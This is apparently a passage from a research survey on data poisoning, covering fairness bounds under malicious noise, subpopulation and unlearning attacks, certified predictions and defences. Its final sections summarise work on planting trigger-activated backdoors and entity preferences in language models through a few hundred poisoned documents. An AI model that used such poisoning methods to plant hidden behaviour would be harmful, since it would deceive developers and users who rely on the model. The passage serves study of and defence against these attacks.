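Let p be the mass of the rarer group. Konstantinov and Lampert construct a class of two functions for which no learner can reliably pick the fairer one under malicious noise. Whatever the learner does and however much data it has, there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/2, its unfairness exceeds that of the better function by at least

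η/(2p(1 − p)(1 − η)),

up to a maximum of 100 percentage points. For small groups this is roughly η/(2p). With η = 2%, the excess is about 5 points if the rarer group makes up 30% of the data, 11 points if it makes up 10%, 35 points if it makes up 3%, and the full 100 points if it makes up 1%.

The proof is a version of the tie argument by Kearns and Li, with group membership added. For p = 10% and η = 2%, it uses four instances and two possible worlds:

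| Instance | Share of clean data | In world A | In world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 88.98% | Majority, positive | Majority, positive |
| x₂ | 8.98% | Minority, negative | Minority, negative |
| x₃ | 1.02% | Minority, positive | Majority, negative |
| x₄ | 1.02% | Majority, negative | Minority, positive |

1. The class has one function for each world, which labels everything correctly there. The two functions disagree about x₃ and x₄.
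2. In world A, the adversary fills its positions with x₃ and x₄ as they would appear in world B. In world B, it does the reverse.
3. In a sample of 100,000, the learner gets about 1,000 copies of each version of x₃ and of x₄ in both worlds, so it cannot tell the worlds apart. In at least one of them, it picks the wrong function with probability 1/2 or more.
4. In world A, the correct function accepts 10.2% of the minority and 98.9% of the majority. The wrong one accepts nobody in the minority and everybody in the majority. Its unfairness is therefore 100 points instead of 88.7.

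In this example the correct function is already very unfair by demographic parity, and the theorem concerns only the unfairness that the adversary adds. The attack also raises the error by η/(1 − η), or 2.04%, which no learner could have avoided.

For equal opportunity, the relevant quantity is the share of the data made up of positive members of the rarer group, which can be much smaller than the group's total share. If the group makes up 10% of the data and one in five of its members is positive, this share is 2%. The adversary can then add about 51 points of unfairness, unless negative examples are also very rare.

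Konstantinov and Lampert also show that an adversary can make a model unfair without making it less accurate. In a second construction, the learned function has the lowest error in the class, but its unfairness under demographic parity exceeds that of an equally accurate function by at least η/(2p), or 10 percentage points when η = 2% and p = 10%. Accuracy tests cannot reveal this difference, and Konstantinov and Lampert warn that it could go unnoticed for a long time if a system does not record its users' protected attributes.

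Malicious noise is enough for all these results, because unfairness depends on proportions within a group, and the adversary can distort those by adding false members. Konstantinov and Lampert leave open whether a nasty adversary can do more damage.

### What a fair learner can guarantee

These lower bounds have the right order of magnitude. Konstantinov and Lampert analyse a learner that minimizes

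(share of mistakes on the training set) + w × (unfairness on the training set),

where the weight w sets how much fairness matters compared with accuracy. With enough data, the same sum on the clean distribution is at most

3η + w × 4η/(p/3 + η)

above the lowest value in the class. The second term is of order η/p, like the lower bound, but its constants are large. It limits unfairness only if p is more than 9η, or 18% when η = 2%, because unfairness cannot exceed 100 points anyway. For a group of 30% and η = 0.1%, the formula allows about 4 points of excess unfairness, while the lower bound is 0.24 points.

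If one function in the class is best in both accuracy and fairness, a second learner can bound error and unfairness separately. It keeps every function whose error and unfairness on the training set are both close to their minimums, and returns any one of them. Setting the thresholds for closeness requires η and the size of the rarer group. For equal opportunity, when a finite class contains a function without errors, a version of this learner needs on the order of 1/η examples instead of 1/η² for a given group size.

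### Fairness constraints and randomized classifiers

The learners above must choose a function from the class. If the law or a company's policy also requires exact fairness, a little corruption can make the best function look unfair and leave only much worse ones. In *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem with randomized classifiers. For each group, the learner follows a function from the class most of the time, and otherwise ignores the applicant's data and accepts with a fixed probability.

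They then ask how much accuracy a learner loses under malicious noise if its classifier must satisfy a fairness condition exactly on the corrupted data:

| Condition | Requirement | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Same share of each group accepted | Order η |
| Calibration | Predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies within each group | Order η |
| Equal opportunity | Same share of each group's positive members accepted | Order √η |
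| Equalized odds | Equal opportunity, and the same share of each group's negative members accepted | Constant |
| Predictive parity | Same share of positives among those accepted from each group | Constant |

A constant loss is one that does not shrink as η does. The calibration result assumes that the learner can choose how to group its predictions after the corruption.

The loss under demographic parity is small because corrupting a small group is easy but correcting for it is cheap. False examples can change the share of a group that a given function accepts by at most

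η/((1 − η)p + η).

At η = 2%, the learner has to change its decisions for about 17% of a group with mass 10%, and about 67% of a group with mass 1%, to restore parity. These changes affect 1.7% of the population in the first case and 0.67% in the second, so the affected share stays near or below η however small the group is.

Under equal opportunity, the correction can be much harder to make. To adjust the share of positive members it accepts, the learner may have to find a few examples among many others. It can instead give up accuracy on the small group, which lowers overall accuracy by at most about p, or adjust its decisions for the large group, which lowers overall accuracy by an amount of order η/p. The worst group size for the learner is p = √η, where the two losses are equal. For η = 1%, this is a group of 10%, and both losses are of order 10%.

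Equalized odds lets the adversary use a small group to ruin the predictions for everyone else. If the group makes up about 2% of the population and η = 2%, the adversary can copy each of the group's genuine examples with the opposite label, so that every instance in the group is positive as often as negative. No classifier can then accept the group's positive members more often than its negative ones. To satisfy the constraint, the learner must also accept positive and negative members of the other 98% at equal rates. If half of them are positive, it gets half of their labels wrong.

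These results are consistent with the lower bounds on unfairness, because Blum and colleagues require fairness only on the corrupted data, and on clean data they measure only accuracy. A classifier can accept the same share of each group in the training set, while its true acceptance rate for a group that makes up 10% of the data differs from the training-set rate by up to about 17 percentage points.

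### When the adversary changes group membership

An adversary can also change only the record of who belongs to which group, leaving the instances and labels intact. People may misreport a protected attribute, or a company may guess it incorrectly from other data. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, study an adversary that sees the whole sample, chooses a share η of the examples and changes their protected attributes at will.

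Such an adversary can erase a group with p ≤ η from the records by assigning all its members to another group. Their examples stay in the training set with the correct labels, so a learner that ignores the protected attribute is unaffected, but a learner that must be fair to the group can no longer identify its members.

Celis and colleagues measure fairness as a ratio, for example the lowest acceptance rate of any group divided by the highest. The aim is to find the most accurate classifier whose ratio is at least some threshold τ, such as 0.8. Their learner minimizes the error on the corrupted data under two constraints:

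1. The ratio on the corrupted data must be at least τ, with a small allowance for corruption.
2. In every group, the accepted members must make up at least a share λ − η of all the data, again with a small allowance.

The second constraint excludes classifiers whose measured acceptance rate in some group depends on a handful of examples, which the adversary could have moved there. The number λ is a lower limit, known in advance, on the mass of the members that the best fair classifier accepts from each group. With enough data, the learner's error is at most slightly more than 2η above that of the best fair classifier, and its ratio falls short of τ by at most slightly more than

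8ητ/(λ − 2η).

The guarantee requires λ > 2η, so every group must have a mass above 2η. If the best fair classifier accepts half of each group, every group needs a mass above 4η, or 8% when η = 2%. Even then, the shortfall may be larger than τ, which makes the guarantee empty. The guaranteed ratio is positive only if λ > 10η. For a group with a mass of 20%, half of which is accepted, λ is 10%. With τ = 0.8 and η = 0.1%, the learner then guarantees a ratio of about 0.73.

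Celis and colleagues prove that some lower limit on group size is necessary. Without one, no learner can guarantee both an error less than 50 percentage points above the best and a ratio within τ − 0.5 of the threshold, however small η is. They also prove that even when λ is known, reducing the shortfall far below order η/λ would greatly reduce accuracy. They state that the learner's guarantee extends to nasty noise, where the adversary can change the whole example.

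In a test on synthetic data, the accuracy of a method designed for random errors in the protected attribute fell from almost 100% to 80% when an adversary changed 5% of the attributes. The new learner's accuracy stayed above 99%, with a similar ratio. Another test used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants, with gender as the protected attribute and η = 3.5%. Against one adversary, the learner raised the ratio from 0.80 to 0.92, but accuracy fell from 67% to 60%.

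### Confining damage to the corrupted group

A fairness condition links the groups to one another, so corruption in one can harm the rest. In *Multigroup Robustness*, Hu, Peale and Shen (2024) instead aim to make each group's predictions depend only on how much corruption falls inside that group.

ERM does not have this property. Suppose a class has two functions, one that labels everything positive and another that labels everything negative, and half the population is positive. If 50,100 of 100,000 training examples are positive, an adversary who relabels 101 of them as negative changes the majority, and ERM switches its prediction for the entire population. All 101 examples could belong to a single group.

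In Hu and colleagues' definition, a model gives each instance a number between 0 and 1. Let f be the model that an algorithm would learn from the clean data, and f′ the one it learns from the corrupted data. The algorithm is multigroup robust for a family of groups if, with high probability, the following holds for every group G in the family:

|average of f(x) − f′(x), counting instances outside G as zero| ≤ (change in the number of positive labels in G)/n + (number of instances added to or removed from G)/n + ε.

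Dividing both sides by the group's mass gives a limit on the change in its average prediction. If an adversary relabels 100 of the 1,000 members of a 1% group, the first term on the right is 0.1%, so the group's average prediction can change by up to 10 points, plus ε/p. If the adversary deletes 100 positive members instead, both terms are 0.1%, and the limit is 20 points.

The groups may overlap, and there may be too many for the learner to train a separate model on each. Hu and colleagues instead correct an ordinary model:

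1. Train any model on the corrupted data.
2. Look for a group in which the sum of the predictions differs from the number of positive labels by more than εn.
3. Move the prediction for every member of that group by ε in the direction that reduces the difference, without going below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat until there is no such group left.

Each correction lowers the average squared error on the training set by at least ε², so there can be at most 1/ε² corrections. The final model is multiaccurate on the corrupted data, so each group's average prediction is close to its average label. Corrupting data outside a group does not change that group's average label. Earlier algorithms of this kind drew fresh data for every correction. Hu and colleagues reuse the whole dataset, which their proof requires because an adversary may have changed any part of it. On clean data, the corrections raise the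 expected squared error by at most 2ε.

They tested the method on United States census data, where the model had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Changing the labels of some of the White men made the predictions of a logistic regression and a small neural network more biased for White women and for Black men and women, whose data had not changed. The corrected models kept this bias low with about the same accuracy.

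The guarantee covers a group's average prediction, which is much weaker than guaranteeing accuracy. If half of a group is positive, a model that gets every member right and one that gets every member wrong both have an average prediction of 0.5. Adding smaller groups to the family can rule out some of these failures, but the guarantee is only useful for small groups if ε is very small. If the corrupted dataset is the same size as the clean one, the slack in the theorem is 4ε, which is divided by the group's share to bound the error in its average prediction. With ε = 0.1%, this gives 4 percentage points for a group of 10% and 40 points for a group of 1%. For 100 groups, the proof requires more than 10¹² examples at this ε, though the experiments show the method can be useful with far less data.

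### What the promise is worth for an erased group

Suppose an adversary removes all 1,000 members of a group from a dataset of 100,000. The fraction of instances removed is 0.01. If they were all positive, the change in labels adds another 0.01, so the definition allows the group's contribution to the average prediction to change by up to 0.02. But this contribution can never change by more than 0.01, because predictions lie between 0 and 1 and the group has a mass of 0.01. Every algorithm therefore satisfies the inequality for this group, including one that always returns the same model.

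Silent relabelling leads to the same result. If the adversary changes all 1,000 positive labels to negative, the change in labels alone is 1%. The correction step can then make the predictions worse by pulling them towards the false labels. If the group is absent instead, the algorithm finds no discrepancy and leaves the original model's predictions unchanged.

The guarantee still has some value for groups other than the erased one. If the adversary left a separate 10% group alone, that group's average prediction changes by no more than the slack. If the erased group was part of the 10% group, the larger group's average can change by up to 20 points. The adversary's replacement points count as corruption in whichever groups it puts them.

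### A different attack for each test example

Guarantees for groups assume that the adversary corrupts the training set once, before anyone uses the model. In instance-targeted poisoning, the adversary can prepare a different attack for each test example. A company might, for example, plant false data in a recommendation system to change what one user sees. Error in this setting is the probability that the learner mislabels a random test example after the adversary has seen both that example and the training data.

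With d instances of mass η each, the adversary can cause an error of order dη, although no single attack corrupts more than a share η of the data. Take η = 2% and 20 disputed instances, each with a mass just under 2%. A further instance, whose label everyone knows, has the remaining 60% or so. The concept class can label the 20 disputed instances in every possible way, so its VC dimension d is 20, and fair coin tosses decide which labelling is the target. The attack then works as follows:

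1. With a probability of about 40%, the test example is one of the disputed instances.
2. The adversary finds all copies of that instance in the training set, just under 2,000 out of 100,000, and replaces them with copies of the undisputed instance.
3. The learner has no information about the label of the test example, so it is wrong half the time.

The error is about 20%, or dη/2. Under ordinary nasty noise, ERM's error would be at most about 4%, because the adversary would have to choose one corrupted training set for all test examples. If each disputed instance has a mass of up to 2η, the adversary can force a tie by relabelling half of that instance's copies. With 20 instances of 4% each, the error is about 40%, or dη.

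Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that the best achievable worst-case error is of order dη if the class contains a function without errors. For every nontrivial class, an adversary can force an error of this order on some distribution, and a deterministic learner can keep the error to this order on any distribution.

A learner can withstand many different attacks by taking a majority vote. Suppose η = 0.1%, d = 5 and the training set has 100,000 examples, so the adversary can change 100 of them. The learner divides the data into 400 blocks of 250 examples and learns one hypothesis from each. On clean data, a good learner with 250 examples has an expected error of at most about d/250, or 2%. The adversary can spoil at most 100 of the 400 votes, so to prevent a correct majority it needs a test example that at least 100 of the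 hypotheses would have mislabelled even without corruption. Since the hypotheses are wrong 2% of the time on average, a quarter or more of them can be wrong together on at most 8% of test examples. This limits the error of the majority vote to 8%, which is 16dη.

A bound of order dη does not protect a group with p ≤ η, because the adversary can erase the group whenever the test example belongs to it.

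### When labels are partly random

In many problems no function in the class is perfect, for example because two patients with the same test results can have different diagnoses. A learner is then judged by its excess error, the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest error in the class. Hanneke and colleagues found that in this setting an adversary with a very small budget can use targeted poisoning to push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%.

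In the simplest case, there is one instance and its label is a fair coin toss, so no predictor can have an error below 50%. Suppose the learner predicts the more common label among 100,000 training examples. As in the earlier coin example, the number of positive labels typically differs from 50,000 by only about 158, so an adversary who can change 500 labels can almost always control which label is more common. The adversary looks at the test example's label and makes the other label the majority, so the learner is almost always wrong.

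*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomized learner can limit the excess error to order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do better. The learner picks a function from the class at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of mistakes the function makes on the training set, so a small change in the data changes these probabilities only a little.

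In the coin example with η = 1%, a simple rule has the same effect. The learner predicts positive with probability 0 if at most 40% of the training labels are positive and with probability 1 if at least 60% are, and the probability rises linearly in between. An adversary who changes 1% of the labels can move this probability by at most 5 points. Hedging also adds at most 2.5 points to the learner's error. This happens, for example, when 55% of labels are positive, because the learner should then always predict positive but does so only 75% of the time. Its total excess error is at most about 7.5 points, compared with √η = 10%.

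A steeper line would reduce the error caused by hedging but give the adversary more influence. The lower bound comes from this trade-off. If a learner does well on clean data, its probability of predicting positive must rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the coin's bias moves from about √η below one half to about √η above. Somewhere in that range, the probability must rise by order √η within a step of order η, and an adversary can attack there.

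With d equally common coins, the adversary can use its whole budget on the coin that the learner will be tested on. That coin's tosses make up only 1/d of the data, so the adversary can corrupt a share dη of them, and the excess error becomes √(dη). The proof draws each coin's bias independently at random so that the learner cannot infer one coin's bias from the others.

The adversary gains nothing from seeing the learner's random choices in advance. Chornomaz and colleagues prove this by converting any randomized learner into one that works with public randomness. In the coin example, the learner could publish a random number between 0 and 1, then predict positive if its probability of predicting positive exceeds that number. If an adversary can lower this probability from 60% to 55%, it can see from the published number whether doing so will change the prediction. But the prediction changes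 only when the number falls between 0.55 and 0.60, which happens 5% of the time.

### Certified predictions

A user cannot tell from the error bounds for targeted poisoning whether a particular prediction is wrong. In *Robustly-Reliable Learners under Poisoning Attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) therefore let the learner either attach a certificate to a prediction or abstain. A certificate for a corruption rate η means that the predicted label is correct if the adversary changed at most a fraction η of the training set and the target function is in the concept class. Earlier certificates guaranteed only that an attack of limited size would not change the prediction, which could be wrong even without an attack.

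The learner keeps every function in the class that makes at most ηn mistakes on the training set. The target is always among them, because it labels every genuine example correctly. If all the remaining functions give the test instance the same label, that label must be correct. If two of them disagree, no learner can give a valid certificate, because an adversary with ηn corruptions could have produced all the mistakes of either one, so either could be the target.

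To check a single instance, the learner can run ERM twice, once over the functions that label the instance positive and once over those that label it negative. Each run finds the fewest training mistakes any of those functions makes, and the learner predicts the label with the lower minimum. The certificate holds for any number of corruptions below the higher minimum. It remains valid under targeted poisoning, because the argument does not depend on when the adversary learns the test instance.

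### When a rare group can receive a certificate

Take again a training set of 100,000 points and η = 2%, and suppose the class contains a function that differs from the target only on one group. The table shows how many mistakes the target and this function each make on the training set, first on clean data and then when a nasty adversary uses its whole budget to give the group the wrong label.

| Group mass | Clean data: target / false function | Certificate? | Attacked data: target / false function | Certificate? |
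|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 / 1,000 | No | 2,000 / 0 | No |
| 3% | 0 / 3,000 | Yes | 2,000 / 1,000 | No |
| 5% | 0 / 5,000 | Yes | 2,000 / 3,000 | Yes |

The 1% group receives no certificate even if the data is clean. Its 1,000 correct labels are fewer than the 2,000 examples an adversary could have changed, so they could all be false. The learner can certify this group only for corruption rates below 1%. The 3% group can receive a certificate, but the adversary can prevent it by relabelling 1,000 of the group's members. The adversary cannot prevent the 5% group from receiving a certificate. Ignoring sampling variation, such a group is certain to receive a certificate if p > 2η and cannot count on one if p ≤ η.

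The 20 disputed instances in the targeted attack each have a mass just under η, so a learner that gives certificates abstains on all of them. It makes no mistakes on them, but it gives no certified answer for about 40% of test examples, whether or not anyone attacks.

A much rarer group can still receive a certificate if every function in the class that mislabels it also mislabels many other examples. In the earlier threshold example, the target changes from negative to positive at 50, and the erased group consists of the numbers between 70 and 75. Suppose that this group makes up 1% of the data and the numbers from 50 to 70 another 10%. A threshold that labels 70 negative also mislabels the numbers from 50 to 70, so it makes about 10,000 mistakes even when the adversary has erased the whole group, and at least 8,000 if the adversary instead uses its 2,000 corruptions on the numbers below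 70. In both cases, the learner can rule out any such threshold and certify the group's positive label.

This certificate depends on the assumption that the target is a threshold. If the class also contained a function that made an exception for numbers between 70 and 75, that function would fit the data just as well after the erasure, and the learner would have to abstain.

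## Attacks on subpopulations of real datasets

Experiments on real data usually give the adversary less freedom than nasty noise does. Most let the adversary add false examples or change labels, but few let it remove genuine ones. They also test neural networks and other common models, which most of the guarantees in earlier sections do not cover.

### The first attacks on groups

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks that aim to make a model fail on one group and work normally elsewhere. The adversary can only add examples to the training set, which it never sees. To make these examples, it takes members of the target group from a separate dataset with the same distribution and gives them a wrong label.

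They defined groups either by annotations, such as a person's age and race, or with an algorithm that sorts the data into 100 clusters of similar examples. The clusters were usually easier to attack, especially when the algorithm measured similarity using a trained neural network's internal representation. On CIFAR-10, the five hardest-hit clusters lost an average of 33 percentage points of accuracy with this method, compared with 19 points when the algorithm compared raw pixels. Attacks seem to work better on groups whose examples the model already represents similarly.

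The table shows the results when the adversary added one false example for each genuine member of a cluster. UTKFace contains photographs of faces, and the model predicts gender. Adult contains United States census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Damage is the fall in accuracy on clean test data, in percentage points.

| Dataset | False examples added to the hardest-hit group | Damage to that group | Average damage to the five hardest-hit groups | Average damage outside those groups |
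|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 144 | 74 | 62 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace | about 29 | 50 | 39 | 2.9 |
| IMDB film reviews | about 129 | 20 | 13 | 0.5 |
| Adult | about 48 | 38 | 34 | 1.4 |

For CIFAR-10, the paper's introduction gives 126 false examples instead of 144. The training sets had 25,000 examples for CIFAR-10, 7,000 for UTKFace and 12,500 for IMDB, so these attacks used corruption rates of about 0.6%, 0.4% and 1%. But the table shows only the groups with the largest losses, and a typical group lost less. The UTKFace figure of 50 points comes from only about 25 test images, judging by the group's share of the data.

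Accuracy outside the target group hardly fell, which makes the attacks look precise, but the groups are so small that even a slight fall elsewhere can cause more mistakes in total than the attack causes within the group. The five hardest-hit UTKFace groups had 38 members each on average, or about 0.5% of the data. Losing 39 points of accuracy within such a group adds about 0.2 points to the overall error, while losing 2.9 points everywhere else adds almost 2.9. Part of the loss outside the group may be ordinary variation between training runs, since one of the IMDB models became slightly more accurate outside the target groups.

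Attacks on annotated groups show how poisoning could harm particular groups of people. With two false examples for each genuine one, accuracy on Adult fell from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women whose education ended with high school. On UTKFace, it fell from 100% to 60% for people over 60 in a category that includes Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and by 15 points for White people aged 30 to 45. The UTKFace model takes only pixels as input, so it had learned something about these groups without the annotations.

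Jagielski and colleagues also found that instance-targeted poisoning is easier when the targets belong to the same cluster. They ran an existing attack with a budget of 500 examples against 30 CIFAR-10 test images at a time. It succeeded on 13.4% of the images when all 30 came from one cluster, and on 7.2% when they were random members of one class.

### Defences against these attacks

Jagielski and colleagues tested several defences. TRIM repeatedly discards the examples the model fits worst, and SEVER discards those that pull the model's parameters in unusual directions. Both were given the exact number of false examples, which a real defender would not know. The table shows the damage to four UTKFace groups, in percentage points, when there were two false examples for every genuine one.

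| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| Second | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| Third | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| Fourth | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM completely undid the attack on the first group but slightly worsened the attack on the fourth. A small artificial dataset shows how TRIM can make an attack worse. It has three groups of 20 genuine examples each, and the adversary adds 30 false examples to one of them. The model then fits that group's false majority better than its genuine minority, so TRIM discards genuine examples and strengthens the attack.

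Two defences designed to find backdoors also did poorly. One, activation clustering, found every false example in an attack on UTKFace but discarded 26% of the training set. The damage to the group fell only from 22 to 19 points, and accuracy elsewhere fell by 3.8 points. On IMDB, it discarded 31% of the data and found fewer than half of the false examples. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends checking such screening separately within each legitimate subgroup, because screening may exclude members of an unusual subgroup far more often than others.

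Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learners cannot be defended at all. The proof assumes that the data consist of k separate groups and that the learner decides locally, which means that it chooses each group's label using only the examples from that group. The argument is short:

1. In a training set of n examples, the smallest group has at most n/k members.
2. The adversary adds a copy of each member with the opposite label.
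3. The group now has equally many examples with each label, and the learner may not use any other data to decide between them.

With 1,000 examples and five groups, 200 additions are always enough. If the smallest group has a mass of 1%, 20 are almost always enough.

The proof uses the same kind of tie as the classical error bounds, and it makes the strong assumption that the learner decides locally. Nearest-neighbour methods and some very flexible linear models do this, and neural networks may do so to some extent. But no group in the experiments fell to 0% accuracy, even when false examples outnumbered genuine ones two to one, whereas a learner that decided purely by the local majority would have got every member wrong. The theorem also covers only automatic defences. A carefully annotated set of trustworthy examples could reveal an attack if it included the group under attack.

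### Why some groups are easier to attack

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, asked what makes a group vulnerable. Their adversary also adds examples, but uses stronger attacks than relabelling borrowed data. For each of 12,317 groups in artificial datasets and 2,736 groups in Adult, they looked for the smallest number of false examples that made a linear classifier misclassify at least half of the group.

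Almost every group was easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily, but the difficulty varied much more between groups when the classes were well separated. In one artificial dataset, the number of false examples needed ranged from 5% to 36% of the size of the clean training set. The average cluster held about 6% of the data, so the hardest attacks probably needed several false examples for each member of the group.

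Neither the size of a group nor the clean model's accuracy on it was a good predictor of vulnerability. A better predictor was

(loss of the best model found that mislabels at least half of the group) − (loss of the clean model),

where both losses are on the clean training data. If this difference is small, the classifier can change its predictions for the group without fitting the other data much worse. If it is large, genuine examples from outside the group resist the attack, as in the threshold example in the previous section.

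The loss difference does not correspond to any obvious property of the people in a group. Two groups of female clerical workers in Adult had similar sizes, and the clean model classified both perfectly. They differed only in whether they were listed as "unmarried" or "not in family". The attack needed false examples equal to about 2% of the training set (roughly 310) for the "unmarried" group and about 7% (roughly 1,100) for the "not in family" group. A stronger attack might need fewer in both cases.

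### Larger models and smaller groups

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are more vulnerable to subpopulation attacks. Their adversary changes the labels of existing examples. They ran 1,626 attacks on Adult, the CelebA photographs and CivilComments, a collection of internet comments that models classify as toxic or not.

When the adversary relabelled two thirds of a group, average damage was 89% higher for the largest model than for the smallest on Adult, 45% higher on CivilComments and 22% higher on CelebA. When it relabelled half, the differences were 82%, 27% and 0%. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to memorization, since a large model can learn an exception for a single group while a small one has to use broad rules.

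The effect was strongest for medium-sized groups. One such group was the 314 non-toxic comments in CivilComments that mentioned Buddhists. The attack reduced accuracy on this group by 2 points for the smallest language model and 82 points for a larger one. For the largest groups, model size made almost no difference, because the attack changed so much of the training data that it worked even on the small models.

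The smallest groups were hard to attack with any model. Average damage to them was about 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA, even at high poisoning rates. Based on label counts alone, one would expect them to be easy to attack, since relabelling more than half of a group reverses its majority, however small the group is. The models apparently did not learn a separate rule for these groups, so the false labels did not carry over to new members. The thresholds for a tie assume that the concept class contains a function that differs from the target only on the group. Even if a real model can represent such a function, training may not produce it.

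This also appears to conflict with the finding that group size does not predict vulnerability, but the two studies measured different things. Rose and colleagues asked how many false examples an attack needs, while Gupta and colleagues gave the adversary a budget proportional to the group's size. If the number needed has little to do with size, a proportional budget will be too small for many small groups and more than enough for many large ones. The models also differed, since Rose and colleagues tested only linear classifiers.

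Two papers pursue similar aims by other means. *(A)iSpy* (2026) considers an attacker who compromises the training software, for example to make the model classify green cars as birds, without needing to poison the dataset. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026), the attacker adds examples of a class that is not part of the task and labels them as a known class. The training set has no correctly labelled examples of the hidden class to counteract the false ones, so the attacker does not need to remove any.

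### Removing genuine examples

Gupta and colleagues build on a theory by Vitaly Feldman, in which many groups in a dataset are so rare that only one training example represents them. A model must memorize such examples to do well on new members of those groups. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang (2020) then found this pattern in real datasets, where they identified pairs of closely related training and test examples. If a group has only one training example, an adversary can erase the group from thedataset by removing that example. The model may still get some members of the group right, as in the comparison by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues described earlier.

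Requests to delete personal data are a practical way to remove points from a training set. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let people ask for their data to be deleted, and a developer may then have to remove its influence from a trained model, which is called machine unlearning. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without the data. Because retraining takes a lot of computation, many methods instead adjust the existing model to approximate a retrained one.

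Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, compared retraining with two approximate methods. They first deleted examples at random. A model retrained without 30% of its training data was almost as accurate as before. Random deletions are spread across all groups, but an adversary could concentrate deletions on one.

They then deleted just 25 chosen images. The table gives the overall accuracy before and after, and the figures for the approximate methods are averages over five runs. The influence method estimates how each deleted example affected the model and reverses that effect. The Fisher method adds noise to the model's parameters. AFHQ is a set of animal photographs.

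| Deleted images | Before | Retrained | Influence method | Fisher method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens (MNIST) | 99.0% | 98.9% | 90.9% | 84.3% |
| Digits with the worst model outputs (MNIST) | 99.0% | 98.7% | 10.9% | 82.4% |
| Deer (CIFAR-10) | 91.5% | 91.0% | 80.3% | 61.7% |
| Wild animals (AFHQ) | 99.3% | 99.4% | 91.3% | 95.9% |

The retrained models lost at most about half a point of accuracy, so the approximate unlearning methods caused most of the damage, not the missing images. These results show that unlearning software can be fragile, but not that removing 25 examples makes a dataset inadequate. They also include only overall accuracy. If the 25 images had been the only examples of some rare group, the retrained model could have failed on that group while its overall accuracy barely changed.

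Jasiorski and colleagues propose to repair a model by training it further on the remaining data and on replacements for the deleted examples. They held back 30% of the training data as a reserve and picked the images most similar to the deleted ones. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy after the Fisher method to 91.4%, slightly above that of the retrained model. In two of six cases, however, further training on the remaining data alone gave the best result. The method could restore information about an erased group only if the reserve still contained some members of that group.

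*Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied malicious deletion requests. In most of its attacks, the adversary asks the developer to delete slightly altered images that were never in the training set, and applying the unlearning method to them damages the model. In the strongest attacks, test accuracy fell to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on the much larger ImageNet.

A developer who has kept the training data can block altered images by replacing each one with its closest match in the training set. The adversary can then choose only among genuine examples, but some choices still do much more damage than others. Huang and colleagues tried 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 images. Deleting an ordinary set left an error of 3.8% on the remaining training data, while deleting the worst set left 30.9%. The unlearning method was again approximate, so the result does not show how much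 accuracy a retrained model would lose.

A developer cannot prevent erasure just by checking that each deletion request concerns real training data. To erase a group with 1,000 members, an adversary would need to control all 1,000 deletion requests, perhaps by having supplied the data itself. A small group could also be erased without an attack if all its members asked for deletion for privacy reasons. Every request would be valid, and the developer would notice the loss only by tracking how many members of the group remained.

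### How many false documents an attacker needs

The theory measures an adversary's budget as a share of the dataset, but an attacker on the internet can usually publish only a limited number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They added malicious documents to the training data of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

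*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes figures showing that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed with the size of the dataset. In most cases 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest dataset. They would have made up about 0.007% of a dataset of 6 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt a trained model.

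However, the planted behaviour was simple, since the models only produced gibberish when they encountered a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that this does not prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data. One likely reason the number stays constant is that ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so little of the clean text a developer adds contradicts the malicious documents.

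Later work suggests that the required budget depends on the behaviour that the attacker wants. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes experiments that added comments to public discussions to make models prefer one of two named entities. Genuine text may also influence such a preference. In a model with 65 million parameters, the share of tests in which it chose the favoured entity rose by the following amounts:

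| False share of the training data | After initial training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |

After instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. These results show that larger models are not more vulnerable in every respect. They do not contradict the backdoor finding, because they concern a different kind of attack.

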